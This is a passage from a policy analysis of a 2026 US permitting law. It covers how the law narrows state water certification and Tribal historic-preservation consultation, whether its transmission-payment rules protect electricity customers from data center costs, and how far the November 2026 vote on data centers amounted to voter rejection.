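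The strength of the veto depends on what a state may consider. In 1994 the Supreme Court ruled that Washington State could require a proposed dam to leave enough water in a river for salmon and steelhead. The state had designated the river as fish habitat, and the Court held that it could protect that use as well as limit pollution. Some states later went further. Washington's reasons for refusing a coal terminal in 2017 included train noise and road traffic, which had much less to do with water.

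Section 1202 of the Act limits the decision to defined "water quality requirements" and makes states meet a higher standard of evidence when someone challenges their decision. State attorneys general feared that the new definition would leave them unable to address some kinds of damage. C2ES Action's lawyers, who studied the text the Senate passed, disagreed. They said the definition still covered a state's own water quality standards, including its designated uses for each river or lake, and that these could cover much of what the attorneys general wanted to protect.

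A pipeline built to supply a data center might cross a trout stream. If digging would fill the stream with mud, the state can still refuse certification or require the company to drill underneath, because it has designated the stream for trout. If the state's real objection is that the pipeline would increase carbon emissions or bring heavy trucks through a village, the state can no longer safely refuse under section 401, which was already a disputed basis for such refusals.

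The higher standard of evidence may be the more serious change. A state usually has to predict harm before a project exists, and predictions are uncertain. The C2ES Action lawyers thought the new standard was "likely meaningful" but not insurmountable. A state with plenty of scientists can probably meet it, but a small Tribal water office facing a pipeline company with hired experts may settle for weak conditions instead of defending a refusal in court.

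States and Tribes therefore keep their veto and their power to set conditions, but on narrower grounds and with more work to defend each decision. In October more than 120 groups objected to the bill's water provisions, and the Center for Biological Diversity's *Over 120 Organizations Oppose Attacks on Clean Water Act in Permitting Bill* (2026) said the provisions, as written in September, would "eviscerate" certification. If C2ES Action's lawyers read the final text correctly, it still protects designated uses, so "eviscerate" seems too strong.

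Clean Water Action's *BAAJA is Sacrificing Clean Water for a Gamble* (2026) made a better argument after the Senate vote. It said the oil and gas industry had wanted these changes for years, that the changes would do little to reduce the permitting delays supporters complained of, and that the clean energy the public would get in return was uncertain. This objection to the trade holds even if states keep most of their power.

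States and Tribes were about to lose some of this power even without the Act. On 2 December, the day before Trump signed the Act, the EPA (2026) announced a final rule on section 401, which it said would return certification to its proper purpose of protecting water quality. The rule limits states and Tribes to considering whether a project's discharges will meet water quality requirements. It also stops them from asking a developer to withdraw and resubmit an application, which some states had done to get more than a year to decide.

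If Congress had rejected BAAJA, as the institute wanted, states would still have faced the EPA's 2026 rule. But a later administration can rewrite that rule, while only Congress can undo section 1202. The EPA narrowed section 401 in 2020, changed the time limits and scope again in 2023 (Gatz and Bowers, *Clean Water Act Section 401*, 2025), and reversed direction once more in 2026. The Act controls where it conflicts with the rule, so a state may be able to use the Act's definition against a stricter reading by the EPA.

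### What state officials asked for

Nine Democratic state attorneys general were more measured than the institute in a letter to Senate leaders on 21 October. State Attorneys General (2026) praised the aim of improving clean energy permitting and said some provisions could help, but warned that others would "unnecessarily intrude upon states' rights" and limit the ability of states and Indigenous peoples to protect health and the environment. They asked for a meeting between their staffs and the sponsors.

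By 9 November the group had grown to 17. The Arizona Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Mayes Urges Congress to Protect State Authority* raised the loss of state power in its headline. The California Attorney General's Office's *Caution, Work in Progress* (2026) called for "additional revisions". Four days later, the institute asked Congress to reject the whole bill. The officials who would have to use these state powers thought the bill threatened those powers, but they were still trying to fix it.

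### Consultation on places sacred to Tribes

Section 106 of the National Historic Preservation Act requires a federal agency to consider how a project would affect historic places before approving it. A 1992 amendment requires the agency to consult any Tribe that attaches religious and cultural significance to a place the project might affect, even if the place is not on the Tribe's own land. Many Tribes have sacred places far from their reservations because the government forced them to move, so this consultation may be their only formal say in projects that affect those places.

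Tribes had a right to take part at each stage and to go to court if an agency left them out, but they never had a veto. The agency could consult a Tribe, agree that a project would destroy a burial ground and approve it anyway. In 2010 the Quechan Tribe persuaded a federal judge to halt a large solar project in California because the Interior Department hadn't consulted it properly. The ruling required the government to consult first but didn't permanently bar it from approving the project.

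In *BAAJA's Empty Promises to Tribal Nations* (2026), Jessie Barrington of the law firm Cultural Heritage Partners compared that process with the bill's preservation title. Barrington used the September text, so the Act may differ in some details, but it still includes the preservation title.

| Stage | Before the Act | Under the September bill |
|---|---|---|
| Finding historic places | The agency had to consult Tribes | The agency "may consult" Tribes, but must ask them for information |
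| Deciding whether the project would do harm | The agency had to consult Tribes | The agency decides alone |
| If the agency finds no harm | A Tribe could object and seek outside review | The agency's duties end |
| If the agency finds harm | The agency consulted Tribes on how to avoid or reduce it | Tribes get 30 days to respond to the agency's report |
| If the agency broke the rules | A court could stop the project | A court can find a violation but can't stop the project for it |

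Consultation is most certain after the agency has found harm, but agencies rarely find any. Barrington reported that 98 percent of the 120,000 projects reviewed under section 106 each year end with no adverse effect. At that rate, about 2,400 a year would reach the later stage. For the rest, an agency could make its decisions with no more input from a Tribe than answers to a request for information.

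Supporters can also use the 98 percent figure to ask why each review needs several rounds of consultation when nearly all of them end without harm. But the figure includes projects that did no harm because a Tribe spoke up early and the developer moved a road or a tower, so it can't show that consultation was unnecessary.

Barrington also objected to how the bill defines a sacred place. It would have to be an identifiable location or feature where an event of continuing religious or cultural significance "occurred". That definition fits a battlefield or the site of a ceremony better than a mountain that is sacred in itself rather than because of a particular event. An agency that reads the definition strictly could decide that such a mountain doesn't qualify, which would end the review.

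Deadlines alone are a weaker objection, because the old regulations already let an agency proceed in some cases if a preservation office didn't answer within 30 days. But missing the deadline now has more serious consequences. Barrington wrote that the agency could go ahead without the Tribe and would not have to reconsider if the Tribe came back later. The Interior Department would also have to take over a Tribal historic preservation office that fell behind. These offices are often late because they have too little money and staff, and a takeover would not give the Tribe more of either.

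The title does offer some money. Section 2302 deals with the Historic Preservation Fund and grants for Tribal preservation officers, but Barrington pointed out that the bill didn't guarantee the funding. Congress often authorizes a program in one law and then provides less money, or none, in the yearly spending bills.

Supporters said the title protected Tribes. The Searchlight Institute, a think tank, said it would write Tribes' role into law and guarantee "a seat from the start", a phrase Barrington quoted. The Institute for Progress argued that Tribes needed the bill because the Advisory Council on Historic Preservation, the federal body that writes the section 106 rules, was drafting weaker ones. A later administration can't repeal a statute on its own, so putting protections in one makes some sense.

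The main protection, the 1992 duty to consult, was already in a statute, so the advisory council could not change it. Barrington noted that even the bill's supporters conceded this. Congress could change the duty, though. The bill kept it but rewrote the process to which it applies, and Barrington feared that the duty would shrink along with the process. The supporters' own comparison criticized the draft rule for giving Tribes "only 60 days" to review an agency's findings, but the bill gave them 30 days.

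Courts may not read the Act as harshly as Barrington does. The words requiring consultation are still there, and judges have long interpreted unclear wording in laws about Tribes in the Tribes' favor. A Tribe could argue that an agency that "may consult" under one provision still must consult under the other. But even if the court agreed, the Act's limit on remedies, if it applied, could let construction continue and destroy a site such as a burial ground.

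Tribal organizations overwhelmingly opposed the title. Nine national and regional groups called for its "immediate rescission", according to Barrington. Before the vote, ICT, a Native news organization, reported Tribal leaders' warnings in *Affordability and jobs act would gut tribal consultation process, leaders warn* (Schafer, 2026). By 17 November, their objections had become central to the Senate debate, according to Heatmap News' *How Tribal Rights Became Central to the Permitting Debate* (2026). Three days later, Huntington (2026) reported in *Affordability and jobs act passes Senate* that Tribes were still condemning the bill for removing consultation requirements.

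Historic preservation groups objected too. After the House vote, the National Trust for Historic Preservation said in *House Passage of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* that the title "fundamentally weakens" the preservation law, and criticized the "hasty process" behind it. Schafer (2026) reported in *Native voices decry passing of sweeping infrastructure bill* that Native lawmakers and advocates who had fought the bill remained defiant.

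The Act weakens a federal duty owed to Tribes under section 106. "Preempts" is the wrong word for this, because the Act displaces no Tribal law. This may be the most serious of the three losses, since states can still refuse water certification and argue against a power line at FERC. Tribes never had a veto, and the Act weakens both the consultation they had instead and the court orders that made agencies take it seriously.

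## Do the payment rules protect other electricity customers?

The Act protects other customers from the cost of long-distance transmission lines, but protects them much less from most other costs on their bills. It makes large data centers pay for the transmission upgrades they cause, plus an extra amount that lowers everyone else's charges. But transmission makes up only about 15 percent of a typical electricity bill. The Act relies mainly on the states to protect customers from the costs of power plants and local wires, and from most of the costs left behind when a data center closes early.

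"Token" is therefore an unfair description of the transmission rule, but it is close to accurate for the rest. Congress may soon weaken the transmission rule. On the day Trump signed the Act, the Senate passed a separate bill that would exempt some data centers from that rule.

### How a data center raises other people's bills

Utilities have usually spread the cost of new lines and substations over all their customers. This causes few complaints when demand growth is slow and widespread, but data centers cluster, so a region can face large costs to serve a handful of customers. Data centers used about 183 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, over 4 percent of the national total, and their share could reach about 12 percent by 2028, according to a March 2026 Senate resolution summarized in Congress.wiki's *Expressing the sense of Congress that the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026).

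Maryland's ratepayer advocate, who represents customers before regulators, filed a complaint about these costs with FERC. The advocate argued that the grid operator PJM was making customers pay for data center lines that didn't benefit them, Howland (2026) reported in *Maryland lawmakers back data center transmission cost complaint at FERC*.

A data center can also raise the wholesale price of power. In PJM's region, power plants earn a capacity payment for promising to be available when demand peaks. Everyone pays the same price for capacity, so a new customer that makes capacity scarcer raises the price for existing customers. Suppose a region needs 100,000 megawatts of capacity and a new 500-megawatt data center pushes the daily price from $100 to $110 per megawatt. The data center pays $55,000 a day for its own capacity, while the other customers together pay an extra $1 million a day.

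PJM's actual prices have risen much more than that. Patel, in a commentary on data center legislation, gave capacity prices of $28.92 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 and $329.17 for 2026–27. A household that draws 2 kilowatts at the peak would account for about $1.76 a month at the lower price and $20 at the higher one. Many households didn't feel the full increase, because some utilities own their power plants and others buy power in advance. Old plants had closed and PJM had become stricter about how much it counted on each plant, which also contributed to the increase. But Patel reported that data centers accounted for 30 of the 32 gigawatts of growth PJM expected through 2030.

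Other customers may also have to pay the remaining cost of equipment when a data center closes early or never opens. The Department of Energy raised this problem in an October filing at FERC, according to *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026). The department argued that tracking which projects open, shrink or get canceled would help regulators charge the cost of new power plants to the customers responsible.

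Data centers can also lower bills by spreading fixed costs over more sales. But Burgess (2026) said in *Data centers could lower your electricity bill. Will utilities let them?* that some utilities were combining new cost estimates with old, lower sales figures to lock in higher rates.

For example, if a utility's yearly costs rise from $1 billion to $1.05 billion while its sales rise from 10 billion to 11 billion kilowatt-hours, its rate should fall from 10 cents to about 9.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the utility divides the new costs by the old sales, it gets a rate of 10.5 cents and collects $105 million a year more than it needs. In this case the utility's calculation, not the data center, raises customers' bills, and only a regulator who checks the sales figures will catch the error.

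### What the Act requires

FERC had begun to act on data centers before Congress did, ordering regional grid operators in June 2026 to deal with problems in how they connected very large customers. Commissioner David LaCerte said FERC would dictate the solutions if the operators failed (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*). But consumer advocates from five states said the order for PJM didn't address who should pay for upgrades to the shared network (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*).

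Section 2107 of the Act addresses that question. Section 2107(a) gives FERC instructions and deadlines for dealing with transmission costs. In *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA*, Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) write that utilities have to charge large data centers more for transmission and use the extra money to reduce what other customers pay. They call this a major shift in federal policy on transmission prices. They were describing the September bill, but Edwards describes the version the Senate passed in similar terms.

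State commissions still control how any savings reach a household's bill. Edwards reported that states "could" use the revenue to reduce rates for existing customers, which does not guarantee that they will.

The second part, section 2107(b), covers other costs and depends on the states. Goggin and colleagues described a "Ratepayer Protection Floor", a set of further protections. States could choose whether to adopt them, even though "floor" usually means a mandatory minimum.

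| Cost | What the Act does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission upgrades for large data centers | Makes the data centers pay | FERC |
| An extra transmission charge, above the cost of the upgrades | Requires it, and uses the money to lower other customers' charges | FERC, then state commissions for retail bills |
| Power plants and local wires | Mostly sets out voluntary steps | State commissions |
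| Higher wholesale prices | Gives no firm guarantee | Mainly grid operators and FERC, with states controlling retail rates |
| Gas pipelines and higher gas prices | Provides no protection for gas customers | FERC and state commissions |

Signing the Act didn't change anyone's electricity bill, because FERC first has to put the transmission rule into effect and utilities then have to change their rates. Developers may also challenge FERC's formula in court, especially if it makes them pay much more than their connection costs.

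### A 500-megawatt data center

Suppose a utility's existing customers need 9,500 megawatts at the peak, and its transmission system costs $950 million a year. To connect a new 500-megawatt data center, the utility must spend $800 million on upgrades, which will cost $80 million a year including financing, taxes and profit.

Without the Act, the utility might add the $80 million to its other transmission costs and charge everyone at the same rate. The total would be $1,030 million for 10,000 megawatts, or $103,000 per megawatt. The data center would pay $51.5 million a year and the other customers would pay $978.5 million, $28.5 million more than if the data center had never come. Some utilities already charged large customers directly for equipment that only those customers used, so the old rules didn't always shift this much cost to other customers.

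Now suppose FERC carries out the Act by charging the data center the full cost of the upgrades plus its normal share of the existing system. FERC could choose another formula, but this one would produce the above-cost charge that supporters describe. The data center would pay $80 million for the upgrades and $47.5 million for its share of the existing system. The other customers would pay $902.5 million, which is $47.5 million less than before the data center arrived.

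| | Shared rate, before the Act | Full charge, under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Data center pays each year | $51.5 million | $127.5 million |
| Other customers pay each year | $978.5 million | $902.5 million |
| Change for other customers while it operates | $28.5 million more | $47.5 million less |
| Change for other customers if it closes and nobody covers the upgrades | About $80 million more | About $80 million more |
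| Change for other customers if it closes and a guarantee covers the upgrades in full | None | None |

The Act would make a difference of $76 million a year in this case, which the utility would spread over a great many customers. If a household pays $150 a month for electricity and transmission is 15 percent of that, the old rule would raise its bill by about 70 cents a month, while the new rule would lower it by about $1.10.

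The old rule's effect on other customers' bills depends on how much the upgrade costs. If the data center needed only a $400 million upgrade, other customers would save $9.5 million a year even with a shared rate, because the data center would help pay for existing lines. In this example, other customers break even when the upgrade costs $500 million. So households don't always subsidize a data center under a shared rate. The Act's rule is most useful where the grid is already full and upgrades are expensive.

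In *This Bipartisan Bill Could Make Data Centers Pay*, Elmer (2026) reported that the bill could make a data center proposed at NAVWAR, a Navy site in San Diego, pay for its own power and grid upgrades.

### If it closes after five years

The utility in the example would normally recover its $800 million over several decades. If it recovers an equal amount each year for 40 years, it still has $700 million to collect when the data center closes after five years. Without a guarantee, the other customers would start paying roughly $80 million a year for upgrades they didn't need.

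Under the Act, other customers would have saved about $237 million while the data center was open. After it closed, the cost of the abandoned upgrades would cancel out those savings in about three years. A rule that makes a data center pay its yearly share therefore protects other customers only while the data center is open.

Evergreen Action, a climate advocacy group, wrote in *BAAJA Is a Clean Energy Affordability Bill* (2026) that the legislation would also keep families from "getting stuck with the bill" if a data center shut down or never opened. FERC may be able to secure that protection for transmission if it makes developers put up enough money in advance. For power plants and local wires, the protection depends on what each state adopts.

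Even a fairly strict state tariff (a utility's official list of prices and terms) may not cover the whole loss. AEP's terms in Ohio include an 85 percent minimum bill and an exit fee of three years' minimum charges. If the utility in the example used the same terms, the exit fee on its $127.5 million yearly transmission charge would be about $325 million, less than half of the $700 million still unpaid.

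In a region short of power, the utility could easily find another customer to use the connection if one badly run company had failed. It would be much harder if the AI industry as a whole had built too much, because other data centers would be closing at the same time. A guarantee has to work in that situation to be worth much, so a deposit or a bank's promise to pay is safer than a promise from the developer. A developer often sets up a separate company for each site, and that company may have nothing left to pay with once the site closes.

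### What households would save

The supporters' best evidence is an estimate by Goggin and colleagues, who work for the consulting firm Grid Strategies. They calculated that utilities could collect $55 billion in transmission costs from data centers, which is $35 billion more than under existing policy and nearly three times as much. Edwards reported that the estimate covers a decade. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures supported the work, and Grid Strategies has an interest in the subject because it works to expand the grid. Still, critics of the rule who call an extra $35 billion token should explain what would be enough.

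Averaged over the whole country, however, the savings would be small. An extra $35 billion over ten years is $3.5 billion a year. Households use a little over a third of the country's electricity, and there are about 140 million of them, so if the savings were divided in proportion to electricity use, the average household would save roughly 80 cents a month. Customers near large groups of data centers would probably save more, and many others would save almost nothing.

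In a memo to congressional staff, Mijin Cha, who teaches environmental studies at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and Kevin Kircher of Purdue University found "little or no affordability benefit" in the bill. They explained why in a post the same day, *BAAJA, data centers, and (un)affordability* (Kircher and Cha, 2026).

Kircher and Cha objected mainly that FERC's firm instructions cover only transmission, which they put at 15 percent of retail bills. They said the steps for the other 85 percent were mostly voluntary. The protection therefore depends on state commissions. Kircher and Cha argued that utilities, which profit from keeping expansion costs in their general rates, have too much influence over many of these commissions.

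This is a good objection, and the increase in PJM's capacity prices strengthens it. A household with 2 kilowatts of peak demand would account for $18 a month more in capacity costs at the new price than at the old one, while the transmission rule might save an average household less than a dollar. The comparison is rough, because data centers caused only part of the price increase and the transmission savings are a national average. But it suggests that the Act's firmest protection doesn't cover the largest cost in PJM's region.

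A heading in the Institute for Progress explainer said the solution was to make data centers pay for "every cost they create". The sponsors may have hoped states would do this, but the Act doesn't require it. Evergreen Action's phrase, "their full share, and then some", describes the transmission rule well, but not the whole bill.

Kircher and Cha also noted that section 2107 protects only electricity customers. A gas utility may spread the cost of extending a pipeline to a data center over everyone who heats a home with gas. If many data centers burn gas, they may also raise its price. A higher gas price would affect electricity bills too, since gas plants supply more of the country's power than any other kind.

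Kircher and Cha cited estimates by the research institute Resources for the Future and the consulting firm Rhodium Group that the bill as a whole would save households $3 to $6 a month on electricity. They said these savings would not arrive for years, and argued that people would be unable to tell them apart from normal changes due to weather or inflation.

They are probably right that people would hardly notice the savings, but $3 to $6 a month for 140 million households adds up to $5 billion to $10 billion a year. The estimates support Kircher and Cha's view that the Act comes nowhere near solving the problem of high electricity prices. They also suggest that most of the savings may come from a better grid and cheaper power, not from charging data centers.

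### Would the charge push data centers off the grid?

Kircher and Cha also warned that a higher charge for using the grid could lead developers to install their own gas turbines. Evergreen Action and other supporters expected that building transmission lines faster would make developers less likely to do so.

The charge makes the grid less attractive, but for many large AI sites it is unlikely to decide the choice between the grid and turbines. The data center in the example pays an extra $76 million a year. A developer who has borrowed $5 billion at 8 percent pays that much interest in about ten weeks. If the grid can supply the site three months sooner than turbines can, the developer might readily accept the charge. If turbines are a year faster, the developer will probably choose them even if the grid charges nothing extra.

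The charge could matter more at the end of that wait, when an extra $76 million a year may be enough reason for a company that already owns turbines to keep running them. FERC could reduce this problem by giving a discount to data centers that agree to use less power when the grid is under strain, since serving them requires fewer upgrades. The discount would have to match a real saving, or other customers would pay for it.

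### The proposed exemption

Congress may amend the Act's transmission rule within its first week. On 3 December the Senate passed S. 5848, a bill to amend the Act, by unanimous consent, which means no senator objected. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, requested the unanimous consent. The House was likely to consider the bill on 8 December under a procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, according to Johnson (2026), in *Congress Is Fast-Tracking A New BAAJA Data-Center Loophole*.

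S. 5848 would exempt some communications facilities from the requirement to pay for grid upgrades. Johnson quoted Bloomberg's description of them as data centers that mainly provide internet or cable access, telecommunications or other communications services. An exemption for those facilities might be reasonable, since utilities aren't planning billions of dollars of new lines to serve buildings that route phone calls.

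The problem is the term "information services", which federal communications law defines broadly enough to include storing, processing and making information available over telecommunications. A chatbot does all three. Earthjustice said the effect was uncertain, but that the exemption might cover cloud services such as Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, AI services such as ChatGPT and Claude, and SpaceX's Starlink facilities.

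FERC and the courts could read the exemption more narrowly, reasoning that Congress wouldn't have written a payment rule for data centers and then exempted nearly all of the large ones. But a developer with $76 million a year at stake would have a strong incentive to argue for the broad reading, and several years of litigation could delay the payments even if the developer lost. Congress could avoid this dispute by excluding AI and general cloud computing from the exemption, or by limiting it to small sites.

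The exemption appeared on 17 November, in late changes to the bill. It caused about 48 hours of quiet panic in Washington, according to Heatmap's *The Freakout Over the Data Center Loophole That Wasn't*. The Senate then passed the main bill without it, and the signed Act does not contain it. The AI Now Institute made its "token" criticism four days before the exemption appeared, so it can't have been referring to the exemption.

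Opponents drafted a letter asking House leaders to stop the new bill. *House Oppose Exemptions to Data Center Ratepayer Protections* (2026) complained that the Senate had passed it "with no debate and no vote". If the House agrees to the bill and regulators read it broadly, the 500-megawatt data center in the example could go back to paying $51.5 million a year, and the institute's word would be much more accurate.

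### Stricter and weaker alternatives

Of Congress's other options for protecting customers, the Ratepayer Protection Act had the most support, passing the House 417 to 3 in September. The bill directed state regulators to consider making large customers pay the full cost of the new power plants and transmission upgrades they needed. Portuondo (2026) explained in *Lawmakers, companies tread carefully on data center energy bill* that states could reject the idea and that a state with a similar policy could qualify for an exemption.

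The bill's payment rules were close to what large technology companies had already promised. In March, at Trump's urging, they signed a pledge to pay for power plants and grid capacity whether or not they used the electricity. Brookings' *The pledge to protect ratepayers from AI data center costs needs enforcement* states its objection in the title. Microsoft and Google endorsed the House bill, and Amazon supported the idea behind it. Their support suggests that the largest companies will accept paying for upgrades, particularly if doing so reduces public hostility to their projects.

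Analysts at ClearView Energy Partners expected the House bill to "largely reinforce" the states' growing adoption of tariffs for very large customers, according to Howland (2026), in *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*. Senator Heinrich blocked the bill in the Senate because he thought it didn't go far enough, and proposed an alternative, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans*.

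BAAJA is stronger than the House bill on transmission because FERC must act whether or not a state agrees. Its advantage is less clear on power plants, where Kircher and Cha's account suggests that states keep much of the freedom Heinrich objected to.

Another dispute was about whether to single out data centers. The House bill originally applied to any project with a peak demand of at least 100 megawatts, but a committee narrowed it to data centers, according to E&E News' *House committee narrows data center energy bill*. The Center for Data Innovation's *Ratepayer Protection Act Should Apply to All Large Electricity Users* (2026) argued for the broader version. That position is reasonable, since a 200-megawatt factory can need the same substation as a 200-megawatt data center. But data centers pose an unusual risk because so many are arriving at once and depend on the same uncertain demand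 for AI.

Stricter bills would give the federal government more control over who pays. The Power for the People Act, proposed by Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, would set more detailed federal rules. A House bill from Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, would give FERC authority over the retail rates of data centers above 50 megawatts and make them pay the full cost of grid upgrades, according to a summary by Congress.wiki (2026).

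The *Guaranteeing Rate Insulation from Data Centers (GRID) Act*, by U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would take a simpler approach by keeping new data centers off the grid. It covers private data centers of 20 megawatts or more, except those that serve certain federal agencies. Starting 180 days after the bill became law, new sites would have to get all their power, including backup power, from sources separate from the grid.

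An existing data center could stay connected for up to ten years, but only with a certificate that it would not increase other customers' electricity rates. The Energy Secretary would issue the certificate one year at a time, after studying the site's effect on connection costs, wholesale prices and capacity charges. If the site did raise rates, its owner could pay credits to offset the increase. Breaking the rules would cost at least $1 million a day.

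| Measure | Size covered | What it protects customers from | Can a state decline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAAJA | Large data centers | Transmission costs, with optional state protections for other costs | Not the federal transmission rule |
| Ratepayer Protection Act | 100 megawatts and above | Costs of new power plants and transmission upgrades | Yes |
| Landsman's bill | Above 50 megawatts | Costs of grid upgrades, with federal control of retail rates | No |
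| GRID Act | 20 megawatts and above | Any increase in electricity rates | No |
| AEP's tariff in Ohio | Large data centers | Unused capacity and part of the cost of leaving early | The state's own regulators approve it |

Ari Peskoe, who directs Harvard Law School's Electricity Law Initiative, thought the GRID Act would achieve its sponsors' goal. In Axios' *Senate data-center costs bill ignites debate over consequences*, he said the bill's merit was its simplicity, because a utility that can't connect a data center can't shift the data center's costs to the public. Critics in the same article doubted that the bill was constitutional and warned that it would stall projects already in development.

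The GRID Act addresses the capacity costs that BAAJA leaves largely to others. In the 500-megawatt example, other customers would avoid the cost of the upgrades and the risk of an early closure, but they would lose the $47.5 million a year that the data center would contribute to the existing system under BAAJA. Like BAAJA, the GRID Act does not protect gas customers, because new sites would probably burn more gas and the certificate for existing sites is based only on electricity rates.

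State tariffs can cover more kinds of cost than BAAJA's transmission rule, and states can adjust them to local conditions. But a developer can look for a state with easier terms, and PJM's capacity prices apply across state borders. A federal minimum covering power plants, capacity and early closures would address both problems better than an optional "floor". The AI Now Institute favors minimum standards of this kind in its toolkit, but they would mean more federal control over electricity rates, which states have guarded closely. Congress could let states set stricter terms, but it can't guarantee protection in every state if states can opt out.

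## Did voters reject the AI buildout in November 2026?

Voters rejected data centers near their homes in almost every place that held a vote, and most of the governors they elected had called for stricter rules. The AI Now Institute's statement treated this as a rejection of the whole AI buildout and implied that voters would also want Congress to reject BAAJA. But voters who oppose a data center next door may not mind one in another state, and even those who want all construction paused may never have heard of a permitting bill. There is very strong evidence of local opposition, mixed evidence of support for a national pause, and almost no evidence of what voters think of the bill.

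### The local ballot measures

In *Voters favored limiting data center development*, written for the election website Ballotpedia, Bonatesta (2026) counted 41 local measures on data centers that went to a vote on 3 November. Voters favored limits in 40 of them. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments, including data centers.

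| What voters did | Measures | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Approved a full ban | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida |
| Approved a partial ban | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine |
| Approved a six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine |
| Approved zoning, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | Ohio (4), Wisconsin |
| Approved a non-binding statement of opposition | 2 | Illinois |
| Rejected a non-binding statement of support | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio |
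| Refused rezoning or another local approval | 6 | Ohio (5), Nevada |
| Rejected a review requirement | 1 | North Dakota |

Some opponents of the bill described these results imprecisely. The day after the election, Brown (2026) wrote in *How BAAJA Would Benefit AI Data Centers* that "dozens" of moratoria had passed. Bonatesta's list has three moratoria and 17 full or partial bans, which are stricter because they have no planned end. Brown was therefore right about voters' mood, despite using the wrong word for most of the measures.

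*The Midterms' Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson* (Slade, Stockton and colleagues, 2026) reports that 77 percent of 265,967 votes favored some restriction, according to a count by the media organization More Perfect Union. The margin was large, but the local measures probably reached well under 1 percent of the 2026 electorate, since roughly 110 million people voted in the 2022 midterms. Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures, and four of Ohio's were about separate pieces of land in one town, Wilmington.

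These places weren't typical, either, because a town usually votes on data centers when a developer wants to build one there and residents have organized against it. Still, all 13 measures that would have helped or endorsed data centers failed, and voters had also favored limits in all six local votes earlier in the year.

### What the winning candidates had promised

In the midterm campaign, candidates and their supporters spent more than $380 million on television ads that mentioned data centers, according to *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026), an Associated Press article published by ABC News. Democrats outspent Republicans on the subject by more than three to one. They also won control of Congress and took governorships from Republicans in Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Nevada and Iowa.

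The article cited a count by Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security consultancy 10a Labs, in which 32 of the 34 winning candidates for governor supported stronger regulation or restrictions and 12 supported bans or moratoria. The institute was therefore right that voters had elected champions of moratoria, but about two-thirds of the winning candidates for governor had not supported a ban or moratorium.

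Winning candidates in Texas made a range of proposals. Ruddock (2026) reported in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa's moratorium was to last only until the legislature could meet and pass restrictions. James Talarico, who won the Senate race, wanted to end the state's sales tax exemption for data centers, which the research group Good Jobs First expects to cost about $3.3 billion. Ending the exemption would make data centers more expensive without stopping any of them, and that decision belongs to the Texas legislature, not the US Senate.

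Clayton Tucker, the first Democrat since 1986 to win the race for Texas agriculture commissioner, told the Associated Press that a pledge to fight data centers had been critical to winning and that ranchers everywhere were worried about their water. Winning candidates are not the most reliable judges of why they won, but a Democrat who wins that office has probably found an issue that crosses party lines.

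The Wisconsin governor's race is harder to interpret. David Crowley, the Democrat, won after first opposing any moratorium and then supporting one under pressure from a Republican opponent. Both candidates were competing to sound tougher on data centers, so the result is weak evidence about whether voters preferred the tougher one. Mike Rogers, the Republican Senate candidate in Michigan, had also backed a "pause" in August.

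### What decided people's votes

Mansoor (2026), in *Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway*, read the Democratic victory mainly as a revolt against data centers. Canary Media's *Voters gave a big middle finger to data centers* (2026) likewise emphasized that Democrats who had campaigned on reining in data centers swept races for Congress and governor.

The national surveys suggest that other things mattered more. In the AP Voter Poll of about 80,000 voters across all 50 states, about 4 in 10 named the economy as the most important issue facing the country and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). That leaves roughly 3 in 10 for every other issue combined. The poll also found most voters exhausted and exasperated by Trump, according to PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026).

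Data centers appeared more important in CBS News exit polls, where they were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue (*Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*, 2026). The two surveys are compatible because a voter can have several major factors but only one most important issue. The categories also overlap, since someone angry about an electricity bill might blame data centers and still tell a pollster that the economy came first.

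In the exit polls, most Republicans opposed a data center in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates. Opposition to data centers extended beyond Democratic voters, but for many people it wasn't strong enough to make them switch parties.

By 5 November, Democrats had also added seats in 54 state legislative chambers across 33 states, Bonatesta's newsletter reported, while Republicans hadn't added seats in any. A swing that broad looks more like a reaction to the president than to data centers, which are concentrated in particular places. A better test would compare districts that fought over a data center with similar districts that didn't. If Democrats gained noticeably more in the first group, the institute would have much stronger evidence.

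### How people feel about a data center nearby

Heatmap News reported in its article on the bill that 71 percent of Americans would oppose a data center near their home, up from 42 percent a year earlier. The figure appears to come from an October survey of 2,500 registered voters, which Heatmap News described in *Data Center Developers Can’t Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026).

Other pollsters found less opposition. Politico's *Poll* (2026) put it at half of Americans in October, and Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* put it at 57%. Rasmussen's polls have tended to favor Republicans, but that can't explain Politico's even lower number.

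| Poll | When | Who answered | Where the data center would be | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap News | October | Probably 2,500 registered voters | Near their home | 71%, up from 42% a year earlier |
| Politico | October | Americans surveyed by PF Global | Within three miles of their home | 50%, up from 28% in January |
| Rasmussen Reports | 15–17 November | 1,045 likely voters | In their community | 57%, up from 52% in July |

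The 21-point gap between two polls taken in the same month is probably due more to differences in the questions than to a change in public opinion. Many people take "near" to mean closer than three miles, and pollsters differ in how readily they let someone answer "not sure". The safest conclusion is that between half and three-quarters of Americans would object, and that the share grew quickly in 2026.

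Opposition to local data centers may have stopped growing by the autumn. Moen (2026) reports in *In a big way, data centers are underwater with the public* that an August survey by Heatmap found 75 percent opposed to a data center in their community. That is slightly more than in October, but a small change in wording could explain the difference.

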